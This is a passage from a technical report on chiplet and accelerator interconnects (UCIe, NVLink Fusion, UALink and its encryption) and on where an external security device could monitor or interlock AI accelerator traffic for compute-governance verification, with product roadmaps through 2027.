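UCIe's physical layer covers the wires, the bump layout and the electrical signals. Its basic unit is a module. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes the module lane by lane. In an advanced package, meaning one with an interposer or bridge, each direction has 64 data wires, four wires for the clock and other timing signals, and two for a slow side channel that the dies use to set up the link and exchange diagnostics. That makes 140 wires per module, not counting spares.

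The die-to-die adapter sits above the physical layer and makes delivery reliable. It groups data into blocks of 256 bytes and attaches a checksum to each. If the checksum doesn't match at the other end, the sending adapter resends the block.

The protocol layer determines what the data means, for example that it is a request to read a certain memory address. UCIe includes mappings for PCIe and for CXL, a related standard for sharing memory between devices. It also has a streaming mode that lets a company use its own protocol. Two chiplets that both comply with UCIe may therefore be unable to work together because they use different protocols.

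Version 3.0, from August 2025, doubled the top data rate. The table's figures are in gigatransfers per second (GT/s), where one transfer is one bit on one wire.

| | Standard package | Advanced package |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring between dies | package substrate | silicon interposer or bridge |
| Bump spacing | 100–130 µm | 25–55 µm |
| Reach | under 25 mm | under 2 mm |
| Data wires per module, each way | 16 | 64 |
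| Data rate per wire | 4–64 GT/s | 4–64 GT/s |
| Module capacity at the top rate, each way | 128 GB/s | 512 GB/s |
| Energy target | 0.5–0.75 pJ/bit | 0.25–0.5 pJ/bit |

An advanced module takes up 0.39 mm of the die's edge. Four of them could carry all of a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic on less than 1.6 mm of edge. UCIe also covers stacked dies, where the bumps are less than 10 µm apart and signals travel almost no distance.

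### Why nobody can add a device after assembly

To insert an interlock into one advanced module, a technician would have to cut 140 wires and connect both ends of each to the new device. The contacts are closer together than the width of a human hair, and a link can have up to four modules.

The signals also can't travel far enough to make a detour. *ChipletPart* (2025) describes a row of chiplets 5 mm wide and 1 mm apart. A wire to the neighbouring chiplet must be at least 1 mm long, and a wire to the one beyond it at least 7 mm, more than three times the reach of an advanced UCIe link. A device outside the package would be even further away. A relay die between the two chiplets could be close enough, but the designer would have to plan for it before the manufacturer made the interposer. The 25 mm reach in a standard package leaves more room, but the wires are still buried in the substrate.

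Manufacturers also usually seal the package by filling the gap under the dies with resin and adding a lid or moulding compound. A specialist laboratory can open a package and may be able to read a few wires, but the work can destroy the chip and would be completely impractical to repeat on thousands of accelerators.

Chip makers face the same obstacle when they debug their own products. The white paper *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, by Das Sharma, notes that engineers can't plug a logic analyser, the usual instrument for watching digital signals, into a package. They can't probe the smallest bumps even on a bare die. UCIe 2.0 therefore added an optional management network that can carry debugging signals from each chiplet to the package's external pins.

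An auditor could conceivably use the same route, but its bandwidth is limited. A sixth-generation PCIe port with 16 lanes carries 128 GB/s each way, a quarter of what one advanced module can carry. The port could deliver samples or summaries of the traffic, and the auditor would have to trust the chip maker's circuits to produce them accurately.

### Four chiplets in Rebellions' Rebel100

Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) describes the Rebel100, an accelerator for running large language models that the South Korean company Rebellions presented at that year's main conference on chip circuits. Four identical compute dies of 320 mm² sit on a silicon interposer, each with its own 36 GB stack of HBM. Their combined area is 1,280 mm², about one and a half times that of the largest die a lithography machine can print.

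The chiplets communicate over advanced UCIe at 16 Gb/s per wire. Rebellions' *Peta-Scale SoC for Massive AI Serving* (2025) gives 1 TB/s per link, counting both directions. One UCIe module carries 256 GB/s at 16 Gb/s per wire, so each link needs four modules and about 560 wires. Tom's Hardware puts the package total at 4 TB/s, which is consistent with four links forming the sides of a square. Each chiplet has three UCIe interfaces, so one may be unused in this layout. Rebellions plans to add chiplets for memory and for external connections.

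These links carry data that a single large die would move over its internal wiring. Every chiplet has a grid of small routers, and the grid continues across UCIe into the next chiplet. One chiplet can fetch data from another's HBM or working memory, and synchronization signals travel the same way. Software treats all four chiplets as one processor. Crossing from one die to another takes about 11 nanoseconds, so a device that held data for another 11 nanoseconds would double the delay.

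The HBM can supply another 4.8 TB/s, according to Rebellions' *Rebel100*. Data enters and leaves the package over two fifth-generation PCIe links, which have a combined capacity of about 256 GB/s, counting both directions. The UCIe links can carry about sixteen times as much.

The actual traffic can be far more lopsided. Rebellions reports 56.8 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for a single user of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte and the accelerator reads all of them for every token, it reads about 4 TB/s from memory. It outputs a few hundred bytes of text per second.

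A security processor on the two PCIe links would see the model's parameters when the operator loads them, then the prompts and answers, as well as whatever the accelerator exchanges with others. It would miss the intermediate results that pass between the chiplets. This doesn't matter for many rules. Petrie and Aarne's log of operations, for example, treats an accelerator as one source, whether it has one die or four. Checking a sample of the arithmetic is harder without the intermediate results, but an external device couldn't see those on a single-die chip either.

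The loss of instructions from the PCIe links may matter more. TechInsights' *Rebellions REBEL-Quad Champions a Chiplet-First Strategy for Large-Scale AI Inference* (2026) describes how the Rebel100, formerly REBEL-Quad, schedules tasks and moves data on the accelerator instead of relying on the host CPU. Fewer detailed commands then need to cross the links, so a device there would have less to compare with the operator's declaration. This results from how work is divided between the CPU and the accelerator, and a designer could divide it the same way on a single die.

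Technicians can still reach the links between Rebel100s. Converge Digest's *Rebellions Integrates Credo ZeroFlap AECs into RebelPOD AI Infrastructure* reports that Rebellions' clusters use active electrical cables, which are copper cables with electronics in their plugs that repair the signal.

### Which links moved, and which were always inside

Most of the traffic inside an accelerator package was already hidden from outside observers before UCIe existed, so chiplets have hidden less than they might seem to.

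| Link | Earlier position | Newer position | Could an outsider reach it before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die to memory | circuit board | inside the package, with HBM | yes, before HBM |
| Between compute dies | wires on a single die | inside the package | no |
| Die to optical engine | board and pluggable module | inside the package, with co-packaged optics | yes; the fibre is still outside |
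| Accelerator to network controller | PCIe link to a card | on the accelerator, in some designs | yes; the network cables are still outside |
| Accelerator to CPU | circuit board | inside the package, in a few designs | yes |
| Accelerator to accelerator | board, connectors or cables | mostly unchanged | yes |

The memory link moved from the board into the package when the first GPUs with HBM came out in 2015, long before the flexHEG proposals. Splitting the compute die moved traffic outward, from within one piece of silicon to the interposer. Outsiders lost no access to that traffic, because it had never passed through a connector.

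The network controller is a more serious case because Petrie and Aarne would begin with the network card. Intel built 24 Ethernet ports into its Gaudi 3 accelerator, each running at 200 Gb/s. Twenty-one connect it to the other accelerators in its server, and three connect it to the wider network. These links have no separate card to replace, though an outsider could still put a relay on the Ethernet cables. The three ports for the wider network together carry 75 GB/s each way, less than the 100 GB/s that Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card can encrypt.

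Only a few products have moved the host interface into the package. AMD's MI300A has CPU and GPU chiplets in one package, so the traffic between them doesn't cross the board. Hertz (2026), in *Exclusive CEO Interview*, reports that Rebellions' modular design would let it add a CPU die to take over work from the host. If the company did so, an external device could no longer observe instructions that now arrive over PCIe.

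Larger packages can also hide traffic from a device on the scale-up network, even if no link moves. An operator who would once have split a job between two single-die GPUs might now run it on one Rubin, where the two halves would exchange data over NV-HBI instead of NVLink. The largest models still need many packages, so the device could still monitor much of their traffic, but a smaller model may fit entirely inside one package. A treaty that counted accelerators would also need to specify whether a package with four compute dies counts as one or four.

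### Chiplets from other companies

Anyone can request the UCIe specification, and companies that join the consortium can build to it with some intellectual property protection. In principle, a third party could therefore design a security chiplet for another company's package without seeing the accelerator's internal design, but it would have to be involved before the package is assembled.

Outside AI hardware, AMD is adding UCIe to its Versal RF chips, which process radio signals, and lists custom security engines among the chiplets customers could attach. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) discusses using UCIe to attach a separate safety chiplet to a powerful processor that lacks the safeguards its use requires. In AI hardware, the UALink Consortium's *Specifications* include a chiplet specification that complies with UCIe 3.0, and Nvidia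 has a bridge chiplet for connecting other companies' chips to NVLink.

The newest version of the standard may open the memory link too. UCIe 4.0, released on 12 November 2026, defines a link between a compute die and the logic die that serves its memory, according to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*. Das Sharma and colleagues had proposed putting a logic die between the processor and a standard HBM stack. In one version of their proposal, the compute die sends ordinary read and write requests, and the logic die handles the memory's detailed timing. A logic die with security functions could check those requests as they pass. But it would be on the accelerator's busiest link and have to keep up with several terabytes per second.

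UCIe can also carry traffic out of the package through a retimer, a chiplet that receives the signal and sends it on over a longer link. Das Sharma's slides on UCIe 3.0 show retimers connecting racks through co-packaged optics. The fibre would then carry a protocol such as CXL, which a third party can learn from a published standard.

The company that designs the package, known as the integrator, still doesn't have to accept anyone's chiplet. UCIe standardises the link and the ways to detect, configure and test what is attached to it, but not which chiplets go into a package, where each sits, or how each gets power and cooling. *Envisioning a Safety Island* notes that the specification also leaves the packaging technology open, although bump spacing still has to match. This requirement is strictest for stacked dies, because a chiplet with bumps 1 µm apart can't bond to one with bumps 9 µm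 apart.

The integrator also has to route traffic through the security chiplet, because a chiplet on a spare port receives only what other chiplets send to it. An I/O chiplet would be better placed, since all data on the package's external links passes through it. The third party would still need to know the protocol. The Rebel100 runs Rebellions' own protocol over UCIe's wires, so a chiplet designed for CXL couldn't interpret its traffic.

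Many accelerators may not have a suitable port. Tom's Hardware says UCIe adoption has been slow so far. Das Sharma's 2024 slides, *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, list Nvidia as a member, but Nvidia uses its own NV-HBI between Rubin's compute dies. Outsiders may not know which products use UCIe, because the link is hidden and, as ServeTheHome's *Rebellions REBEL-Quad UCIe and 144GB HBM3E Accelerator at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) notes, each company decides whether to advertise it.

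An integrator could also control a security chiplet through its firmware. Das Sharma's white paper *UCIe 3.0 Specification* describes a "director" chiplet that can fetch firmware from outside the package and load it onto the other chiplets when they start. If the integrator's director loaded the security chiplet's firmware, the integrator could replace the program that auditors had approved. To prevent this, the security chiplet would need to check the firmware's signature against keys that the integrator can't change. UCIe 4.0 adds ways to verify a chiplet's state, but the integrator still decides whether to include the security chiplet.

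## NVLink Fusion and UALink: the links to switches and host processors

Nobody can add a device to a UCIe link after assembly, but most accelerators still exchange data over copper links that a technician can unplug. Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies attach their own CPUs and accelerators to Nvidia's copper network. UALink is an open standard for the same kind of network, and its founders include AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Both networks use cables outside the package, so the main obstacles to adding an external security processor are the signalling on those cables and, increasingly, encryption.

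### From the accelerator to the switch

Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* describes a 72-GPU rack of the Blackwell generation. Eighteen compute trays hold four GPUs each, and nine switch trays hold two switch chips each. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip. The trays plug into the "spine", a backplane of copper cables at the rear of the rack.

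Data leaves the GPU through a circuit called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), which combines many slow parallel bits into one fast stream. The stream crosses the package, the tray's circuit board, a connector, the cable and a second connector before it reaches the switch chip, where another SerDes turns it back into parallel bits. Each stream needs a pair of wires carrying opposite voltages. The receiver measures the difference between them, which cancels interference that affects both wires equally.

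A Blackwell NVLink connection carries 50 GB/s each way, or two 200 Gb/s streams out and two in, so it needs four pairs:

18 connections × 4 pairs = 72 pairs per GPU

72 GPUs × 72 pairs = 5,184 pairs per rack

The most likely place to insert a device is where a tray meets the spine, because the connectors there already gather the pairs. A device at a single switch tray would receive only about a ninth of a GPU's traffic, because the GPU spreads its traffic across all the switch chips.

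Copper links have no good equivalent of the splitters that can copy light from a fibre. A simple resistive splitter halves the voltage at each output, a loss of 6 dB, and at these speeds the signal is already barely usable after a metre of cable. The splice would also reflect part of the signal back towards the sender. A device on this copper therefore has to receive the signal and send out a new one.

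### Two directions on one pair of wires

For Rubin, Nvidia doubled NVLink's planned bandwidth within the same rack design, reportedly by sending data in both directions over each pair of wires at once. The voltage at any point on the pair is then the sum of two signals. Each end subtracts its own signal and that signal's echoes from the voltage it measures, which leaves the signal from the other end.

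A device in the middle measures the same sum but has no separate copy of either part. It could use a directional coupler, which separates waves by their direction of travel, but the separation is never perfect. Any extra joint also sends an echo back to each end, which can misread it as incoming data.

Several companies sell taps for Gigabit Ethernet, which has sent data both ways on each copper pair since 1999. These taps end the link on one side and start a new one on the other, with a full transceiver facing each way. A third party could in principle build a similar tap for NVLink, but its transceivers would have to match Nvidia's, and Nvidia hasn't published the details.

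Retimers already do something similar on other links, including the active cables in Rebellions' clusters. They recover the bits from a weakened signal and send out a clean copy. UALink's designers adopted Ethernet's electrical layer partly so that builders could reuse Ethernet cables, connectors and retimers, as Kalyanasundharam (2025) explains in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*. A chip can therefore be placed partway along a 200 Gb/s lane without breaking the link.

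A security device would need to do much more than a retimer, which passes bits along without detecting where a message begins. To inspect messages, the device would have to decode the error correction and reassemble the data. Blocking them would also require enough memory to hold a message until the check finished. Such a device would resemble a small switch with two ports. NVLink's spine is plain copper without retimers, so there is no existing chip on the cable for a third party to replace.

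### NVLink Fusion's bridge chiplet

Cloud companies that design their own accelerators have had to develop a scale-up network to go with them. With NVLink Fusion they can buy Nvidia's instead, including the racks, the spine and the switches. When Nvidia announced the programme in May 2025, a customer could combine either its own CPU with Nvidia's GPUs or its own accelerator with Nvidia's CPU, according to CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025). Nvidia says Amazon is using the programme for its Trainium4 accelerator.

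Suppose one custom accelerator writes data into another's memory:

1. The compute die creates a write request. Its format resembles CHI, a protocol from the chip designer Arm for moving memory requests around a chip.
2. The request crosses a UCIe link to Nvidia's bridge chiplet in the same package.
3. The chiplet translates the request into NVLink's format, and its SerDes sends it out of the package.
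4. The signal crosses the tray's connector and the copper spine to an Nvidia switch chip.
5. The switch sends it over another cable to the second accelerator, whose bridge chiplet translates it back.

The UCIe link and the translation are sealed inside the package, but the cables are the same ones that Nvidia's own GPUs use. NVLink Fusion therefore keeps the external attachment point, though it changes whose help a third party needs. If Amazon designs both the accelerator and its network, it can build or commission a security device for the cable. Once the cable carries NVLink, Amazon would need Nvidia's cooperation too. However, a device that Nvidia agreed to support could work with several companies' accelerators, because they would share one type of rack and one protocol.

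Nvidia also controls the software. In Nvidia's design, the bridge chiplet runs Nvidia firmware, and Nvidia's management software sets the routes through the switches. The switches can divide a rack into partitions that can't exchange data. An authority could use these partitions to isolate an accelerator without adding hardware, but it would have to trust Nvidia's software and the operator running it.

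The same design allows a custom network card, so the card-based interlock that Petrie and Aarne would build first is still possible in an NVLink Fusion rack.

### Three ways to connect the CPU

How easily a third party can get between an accelerator and its CPU depends on the type of host interface.

| | PCIe | NVLink-C2C | CPU in the accelerator package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | H100 server | Nvidia's Grace and Vera CPUs | AMD's MI300A |
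| Path | circuit board, often with a slot or cable | short wires on a shared board | wiring between dies |
| Bandwidth, both directions | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s (Grace), 1.8 TB/s (Vera) | not exposed outside the package |
| Who could insert a device | a third party, using standard parts | the board's designer, with Nvidia's help | only the package's designer |

PCIe is a public standard, and engineers routinely insert devices on it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes bus analysers that sit between a CPU and a GPU and record everything that passes, and it treats them as a threat. One of Nvidia's stated goals for confidential computing is to prevent interposers on PCIe and memory links from leaking data or code.

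In confidential mode, the GPU's driver on the CPU and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. A device that recorded the whole exchange still couldn't work out the key from it. The device also couldn't easily pose as the GPU, because each GPU proves its identity with a private signing key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacturing, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

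Without encryption, a device on PCIe could read the commands sent to the GPU, though they may not reveal much. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that one step of a model's work can involve hundreds or thousands of commands. To save time, most software records the sequence once and replays it with a single command. A device that missed the recording would see only the replay command.

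Keeping up with host traffic would be fairly easy while a model is answering questions, because only a few kilobytes cross the host interface for each token, according to Verma and Drean. They measured 7.4 microseconds to issue one command on an unencrypted Blackwell system, so a delay of 100 nanoseconds would increase that time by little more than 1%. Loading a terabyte of model weights would be more demanding, but it happens only at startup.

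NVLink-C2C is much harder to reach. Each board in a Blackwell rack holds one Grace CPU and two GPUs, joined by soldered connections with no plug. To add a device between them, someone would have to redesign the board and obtain Nvidia's circuits for both sides of the new chip. Nvidia offers those circuits through NVLink Fusion to companies that make CPUs and accelerators. A company that supplied the CPU could also design it to log GPU commands, so no added device would be needed.

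The GPU has a separate connection to its network card. In GB300 racks, this connection uses sixth-generation PCIe without a standalone PCIe switch, according to Nvidia's description of how custom chips fit into its racks. Leaving out the switch removes one place to read the traffic between the GPU and the outside network, but the card can still be replaced.

AMD's MI300A eliminates the host interface. Its package contains 24 CPU cores, six GPU dies and 128 GB of memory that they share. The CPU can give the GPU a job by writing it to this memory, and the GPU reads the data in place. A device outside the package could still observe data arriving from storage and the network, but not the CPU's instructions to the GPU for using it. AMD designed the MI300A mainly for supercomputers. The related MI300X, which AMD aimed at AI data centres, connects to a separate CPU over PCIe.

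### UALink's layers and its single tier of switches

UALink lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly, so most of its traffic consists of small memory requests. Kalyanasundharam, an AMD engineer who co-chairs the consortium's technical task force, describes four layers:

| Layer | Function | Unit of data |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | creates read and write requests and their responses | up to 256 bytes per request |
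| Transaction | packs requests and responses together | 64 bytes |
| Data link | adds a checksum and resends damaged blocks | 640 bytes |
| Physical | adds error correction and sends the bits over Ethernet-style lanes | 680 bytes |

One 640-byte block can hold requests for several accelerators, according to the UALink Consortium's *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview* (2025). This makes the link efficient but gives a monitoring device more work. The transaction layer can also shorten a memory address if both ends have stored an earlier one. A device that joined partway through would lack the earlier addresses and couldn't interpret the shortened ones.

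The switches form a single tier. Each accelerator has several ports, each connected to a different switch. Every switch has a port for every accelerator, so a message crosses exactly one switch. Monitoring all the switches would therefore capture all the traffic between accelerators, unless someone had added a hidden cable. A monitor on just one switch would capture only a fraction of it, because accelerators divide their traffic evenly among their ports.

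A group of accelerators connected this way is called a "pod". Each accelerator has a 10-bit identifier, so a pod can have up to 1,024 of them. Kurtis Bowman, the consortium's chairman, told Converge Digest that the switches now in development have 256 to 512 lanes, enough for 128 to 256 accelerators at two lanes each. A full pod of 1,024 would need a switch with at least 1,024 lanes. Cables must be shorter than four metres, so a pod occupies one to four racks.

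UALink doesn't define the host interface. According to the consortium's slides, that interface can use PCIe, CXL, CHI or another standard, so we can't tell from an accelerator's use of UALink whether an outsider can reach its instructions.

In April 2026, the consortium released four specifications, which Converge Digest summarises:

- *Common Specification 2.0* allows switches to do some of the computing.
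- *Data Link and Physical Layer Specification 2.0* separates the lower layers from the rest, so that faster lanes don't require changes above them.
- *Manageability Specification 1.0* defines central control of a pod through standard software interfaces.
- *Chiplet Specification 1.0* defines how to put UALink on a separate chiplet, using UCIe 3.0.

The second would help anyone who builds a security device, because a new lane speed would require new transceivers but the logic that interprets the requests could stay the same.

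The chiplet would do much the same job as Nvidia's bridge. A tentative drawing in the UALink Consortium's August 2025 slides shows protocol messages crossing UCIe to a chiplet that contains the transaction, data link and physical layers. Accelerator makers could buy the chiplet from outside suppliers, according to Bowman, whereas Nvidia designed the NVLink bridge itself. In both designs, the memory requests are harder to reach on the UCIe side, and the cable comes out of the chiplet.

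### Where UALinkSec encrypts and decrypts

UALink's optional encryption, UALinkSec, is designed to defend against the kind of device that an external security processor would be. Kalyanasundharam writes that it protects against a physical adversary who "may have placed a device (e.g., an interposer)" to read or alter the traffic. Secure-IC's product page, *UALinkSec ENGINE*, also lists protection against physical interposers among the uses. The encryption would protect traffic from a treaty inspector's device just as it would from a spy's.

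Accounts differ on where the encryption ends. *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up* (Shukla, 2026) describes version 1.0 as having encryption "at the link level". Read literally, this would mean that the switch decrypts data arriving from an accelerator and encrypts it again for the next cable. Kalyanasundharam instead shows data staying encrypted from one accelerator to the other, passing through a switch that can't decrypt it.

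The second account is more convincing because it fits the products. Shukla's own company, Synopsys, sells a UALinkSec circuit for accelerator makers to build into their chips. Neustadter and van der Leest explain in *Securing UALink* (2026) that the circuit connects at the protocol interface, and SemiWiki places it between the protocol and transaction layers. So the sending accelerator encrypts each request before packing it for the cable, and the receiving accelerator decrypts it after unpacking. The switch handles only the layers below. It still has to read the identifiers to route the data, so a device on the cable could learn which accelerators communicate and how much they send.

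If an accelerator has a UALink chiplet, either the compute die or the chiplet could encrypt the data, because the protocol messages pass from one to the other. The data on the cable is encrypted in both cases, but a chiplet from an outside supplier would receive readable data unless the compute die encrypted it first.

An external device would need keys to read further. In systems with confidential computing, the customer who rents the accelerators controls UALinkSec through a protected environment that the data centre's operator can't inspect. Under an agreement about AI development, that customer would probably be the developer being inspected, so an inspector would need cooperation from both the developer and the operator. Cadence's UALinkSec circuit uses a master key for each pair of accelerators. A pod of 256 accelerators has 32,640 possible pairs, so handing over the keys would have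 to be automated.

In Synopsys's design, the keys come from a root secret that the chip regenerates from tiny physical variations in its silicon. The developer could give the inspector's device the temporary keys derived from the root secret and replace them regularly, so the root secret would never have to leave the chip.

UALinkSec products use AES-GCM, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key, so anyone with the key to read the traffic can also forge it. This is tolerable for a passive network tap, which can't send anything over the cable. But an interlock with the same key could change a message without either accelerator detecting it, and a developer might reasonably refuse to share keys with it.

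The developer could also switch UALinkSec off, since the standard doesn't require it to be active. A treaty could require the developer to switch it off, but that would remove its protection against everyone else with access to the cables. A secure enclosure around the whole pod could replace some of that protection.

### Switches that do arithmetic

Encryption from accelerator to accelerator conflicts with another trend. When accelerators train a model together, each one calculates its own adjustments to the model. An operation called an all-reduce adds up these adjustments and gives every accelerator the total. If four accelerators hold 3, 5, 2 and 6, each ends up with 16.

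Without help from the switch, the accelerators commonly pass partial sums around a ring. With *n* accelerators, each has to send

2 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

times the size of its own data, or 1.97 times for a rack of 72. If the switch does the addition, each accelerator sends its data once and receives the total once. This almost halves the traffic, which explains why Nvidia gives a Blackwell rack 130 TB/s for ordinary exchanges but an effective 260 TB/s for an all-reduce. Bowman expects the UALink version to improve performance by 15% to 20% on certain workloads.

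The switch has to decrypt the numbers to add them, because adding two values encrypted with AES doesn't produce an encrypted version of their sum. Shukla explains that in UALink 2.0, data one accelerator sends to another passes through the switch untouched, but the switch can decrypt data for a shared calculation, process it and encrypt the result. The customer therefore has to trust the switch too, and the specification defines how the switch proves its identity and obtains keys.

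This makes some of the data readable outside the accelerator package, inside the switch chip. Both cables still carry encrypted data, so placing a device beside the switch gives no advantage. But several companies can make UALink switches, and one of them could include monitoring circuits in the chip. The developer would have to approve that switch, because its accelerators wouldn't share keys with a switch that failed to authenticate.

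Such a switch could read only some of the traffic. Verma and Drean note that all-reduce is frequent when several GPUs divide up each layer of a model, in both training and use. All-reduce is of little help in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. A UALink 2.0 switch would forward those transfers between accelerators without decrypting them.

### What Nvidia has published about NVLink encryption

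Nvidia has changed its approach with each generation. On Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, the confidential mode for eight GPUs leaves NVLink unencrypted. The switches are inside the trusted boundary, so they can read data and do arithmetic on it. On Blackwell, the GPUs encrypt NVLink and the switches are outside the boundary. Verma and Drean found that this stops the switches from doing arithmetic on the data, because they can no longer read it.

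| System | Data on the cable | What the switch can read |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight GPUs in confidential mode | unencrypted | everything |
| Blackwell, confidential mode | encrypted between GPUs | not the data; computing in the switch is off |
| UALink 1.0 with UALinkSec | encrypted between accelerators | identifiers, but not the data |
| UALink 2.0 with encryption | encrypted | identifiers and data for shared calculations |

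Blackwell has dedicated hardware for NVLink encryption that runs at close to full speed, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Another user in the thread couldn't find any public documentation. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU uses 256-bit AES-GCM on all data entering and leaving it, and they describe how a GPU and the driver establish a shared key. They don't explain how two GPUs establish a key for NVLink, or which parts of a message stay unencrypted for routing. A third party would need to know both to build a device to decrypt the traffic.

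In measurements made outside Nvidia, Verma and Drean found that Blackwell keeps about 89% of its NVLink bandwidth for large transfers in confidential mode, but that each exchange takes 10 to 15 microseconds longer. Hopper has nearly the same delay and doesn't encrypt NVLink, so the encryption itself is probably not the cause. Verma and Drean suspect the firmware that sets up each exchange.

Confidential computing as a whole can reduce performance more. In Nvidia's tests of one large model on Blackwell, it reduced output by 1% to 7.5%. Verma and Drean measured reductions of 21% and 30% in two training runs on Blackwell. They work for Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential AI services, so they have little reason to exaggerate the reduction. A developer training models in its own data centre may decide the protection isn't worth the lost performance, and the data passing through a device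 on the cable would then be unencrypted.

The published Blackwell mode also covers at most eight GPUs, so a job that uses all 72 in a rack presumably runs without NVLink encryption. Rubin removes that limit. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection, including all of NVLink, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same performance as without encryption. If that is true in practice, developers will have less reason to leave encryption off. Nvidia also advertises that Rubin's switches can perform computations, but its public descriptions don't make clear whether this works in confidential mode or who would hold the keys.

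An inspector can't easily replace the lost data with data from elsewhere on the machine. In confidential mode, the GPU switches off the performance counters that measure how busy its circuits are. It also limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health.

### What an outsider would need to build

The four questions from the start apply to the two networks as follows:

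| | NVLink, including NVLink Fusion | UALink |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone insert a device? | at the tray connectors, with transceivers that match Nvidia's | on the cable or at its connectors, with Ethernet-style parts |
| Does all the relevant traffic pass? | only with devices on all the connections; the host interface and network card need their own | the same |
| Can the device read it? | only with Nvidia's protocol, and with keys if encryption is on | the protocol is public; needs keys if UALinkSec is on |
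| Can it keep up? | must handle about 1.5 TB/s each way for a Rubin GPU under Nvidia's reduced specification (1.8 TB/s in the launch specification) | must handle 100 GB/s each way for a four-lane port |

UALink has a clear advantage in design work because a third party can read the specification and buy much of the electrical hardware. AMD's Helios racks run UALink over Ethernet switches, according to SemiAnalysis' *UALink*, and many Ethernet switches can already copy traffic from one port to another.

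The licence for the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025) allows free evaluation inside a company, but non-members who build a product from the specification do so at their own legal risk. An organisation that wanted to make security devices would probably join the consortium, which has more than 100 members, or hire a member company.

The speed of each port is also manageable, since the 100 GB/s on a four-lane UALink port equals the rate at which Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card can encrypt data. An accelerator with twelve such ports would need about twelve times that capacity in each direction, and the devices on the separate ports would have to share records to reconstruct a large transfer.

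Delay is harder to hide. Sharada Yeluri, an engineer at Juniper Networks, estimated on APNIC's blog that a UALink message takes about 471 nanoseconds to travel between accelerators. Of this, 150 nanoseconds go on the transmitting and receiving circuits for each cable. A device that ends the link and starts a new one adds another set of those circuits. If every accelerator has one, each message passes through two:

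471 + 2 × 150 = 771 nanoseconds

A read request makes a round trip, so it would take 1,542 nanoseconds instead of 942, not counting the time the device spends on checks. This is 64% longer and well above UALink's target of less than one microsecond. Monitoring circuits inside the switch would avoid most of this delay because the switch already receives and resends every message.

On these networks, an interlock that silently withheld a request could also crash the whole job. An ordinary data centre network can lose a message and send it again, but an accelerator that reads another's memory needs a reply, much as it does when it reads its own. Yeluri points out that an uncorrected error can halt the program running on the accelerator. A crash may be acceptable if a rule forbids the job outright, but to enforce a rule that forbids only some messages, the interlock would have to send a valid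 refusal in the network's own protocol, and the accelerators' software would have to be able to handle it.

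## When the interfaces will move: product roadmaps and installed hardware

Nvidia connects the GPUs in its current racks with copper, and its published plans keep copper inside most racks until at least 2028. Co-packaged optics have arrived first in the switches between racks. It would take years to add a security processor to the accelerator itself, and years more to replace the accelerators already in data centres. The dates below determine how long an external security processor could be used before one inside the package was ready to replace it.

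### What has shipped by December 2026

When Nvidia published *NVIDIA Vera Rubin POD* (2026) in March, its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack was in full production and due to ship in the second half of the year. The number after "NVL" is the number of GPUs on one NVLink network. The rack's 72 GPUs exchange data over a copper spine of about 5,000 cables in four cartridges.

The co-packaged optics are in the scale-out network. Nvidia's Spectrum-X photonic switches entered full production in May, according to Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer*. Lambda announced on 16 November that Nvidia's photonic switches were connecting more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or about 140 racks, in Quebec. Lambda and Nvidia describe this as the first large-scale deployment for production work (Rojas 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA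 photonics switches*). The GPUs there still use copper NVLink.

Nvidia's newest Ethernet rack still has 32 cages for pluggable transceivers on the front of each switch tray, so data centres will probably contain both pluggable and co-packaged optics for years.

Another of Nvidia's 2026 products already has a programmable chip outside the accelerator package. The Groq 3 LPX is a rack of accelerators called LPUs, designed to answer queries very quickly. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, expected it to ship in the third quarter. LPUs have no PCIe circuits, so each group of eight shares an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA translates the LPUs' traffic into PCIe for the CPU and into Ethernet for the scale-out network. With Nvidia's cooperation, it could perhaps log both. It would miss traffic between LPUs, which travels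 over separate copper links.

### Rubin Ultra in 2027

Nvidia's next GPU, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027. It will have four compute dies in each package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), so more of the traffic between dies will stay inside the package. The NVLink connections leaving it will still be copper.

Nvidia has announced three system sizes. The NVL72 uses the current Oberon rack design, and the NVL144 uses a denser rack called Kyber. The NVL576 combines eight 72-GPU racks into one NVLink network with two layers of switches. Patel and colleagues also expect an NVL288, which would join two Kyber racks with copper.

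The NVL576 is the first NVLink system to use optics. Inside each rack, copper connects the GPUs to the switches, and co-packaged optics on the switches carry data between racks. A message to a GPU in another rack therefore leaves the first GPU on copper, crosses between the racks on fibre and reaches the second GPU on copper. An interlock at the GPU's tray connector could still intercept it as an electrical signal.

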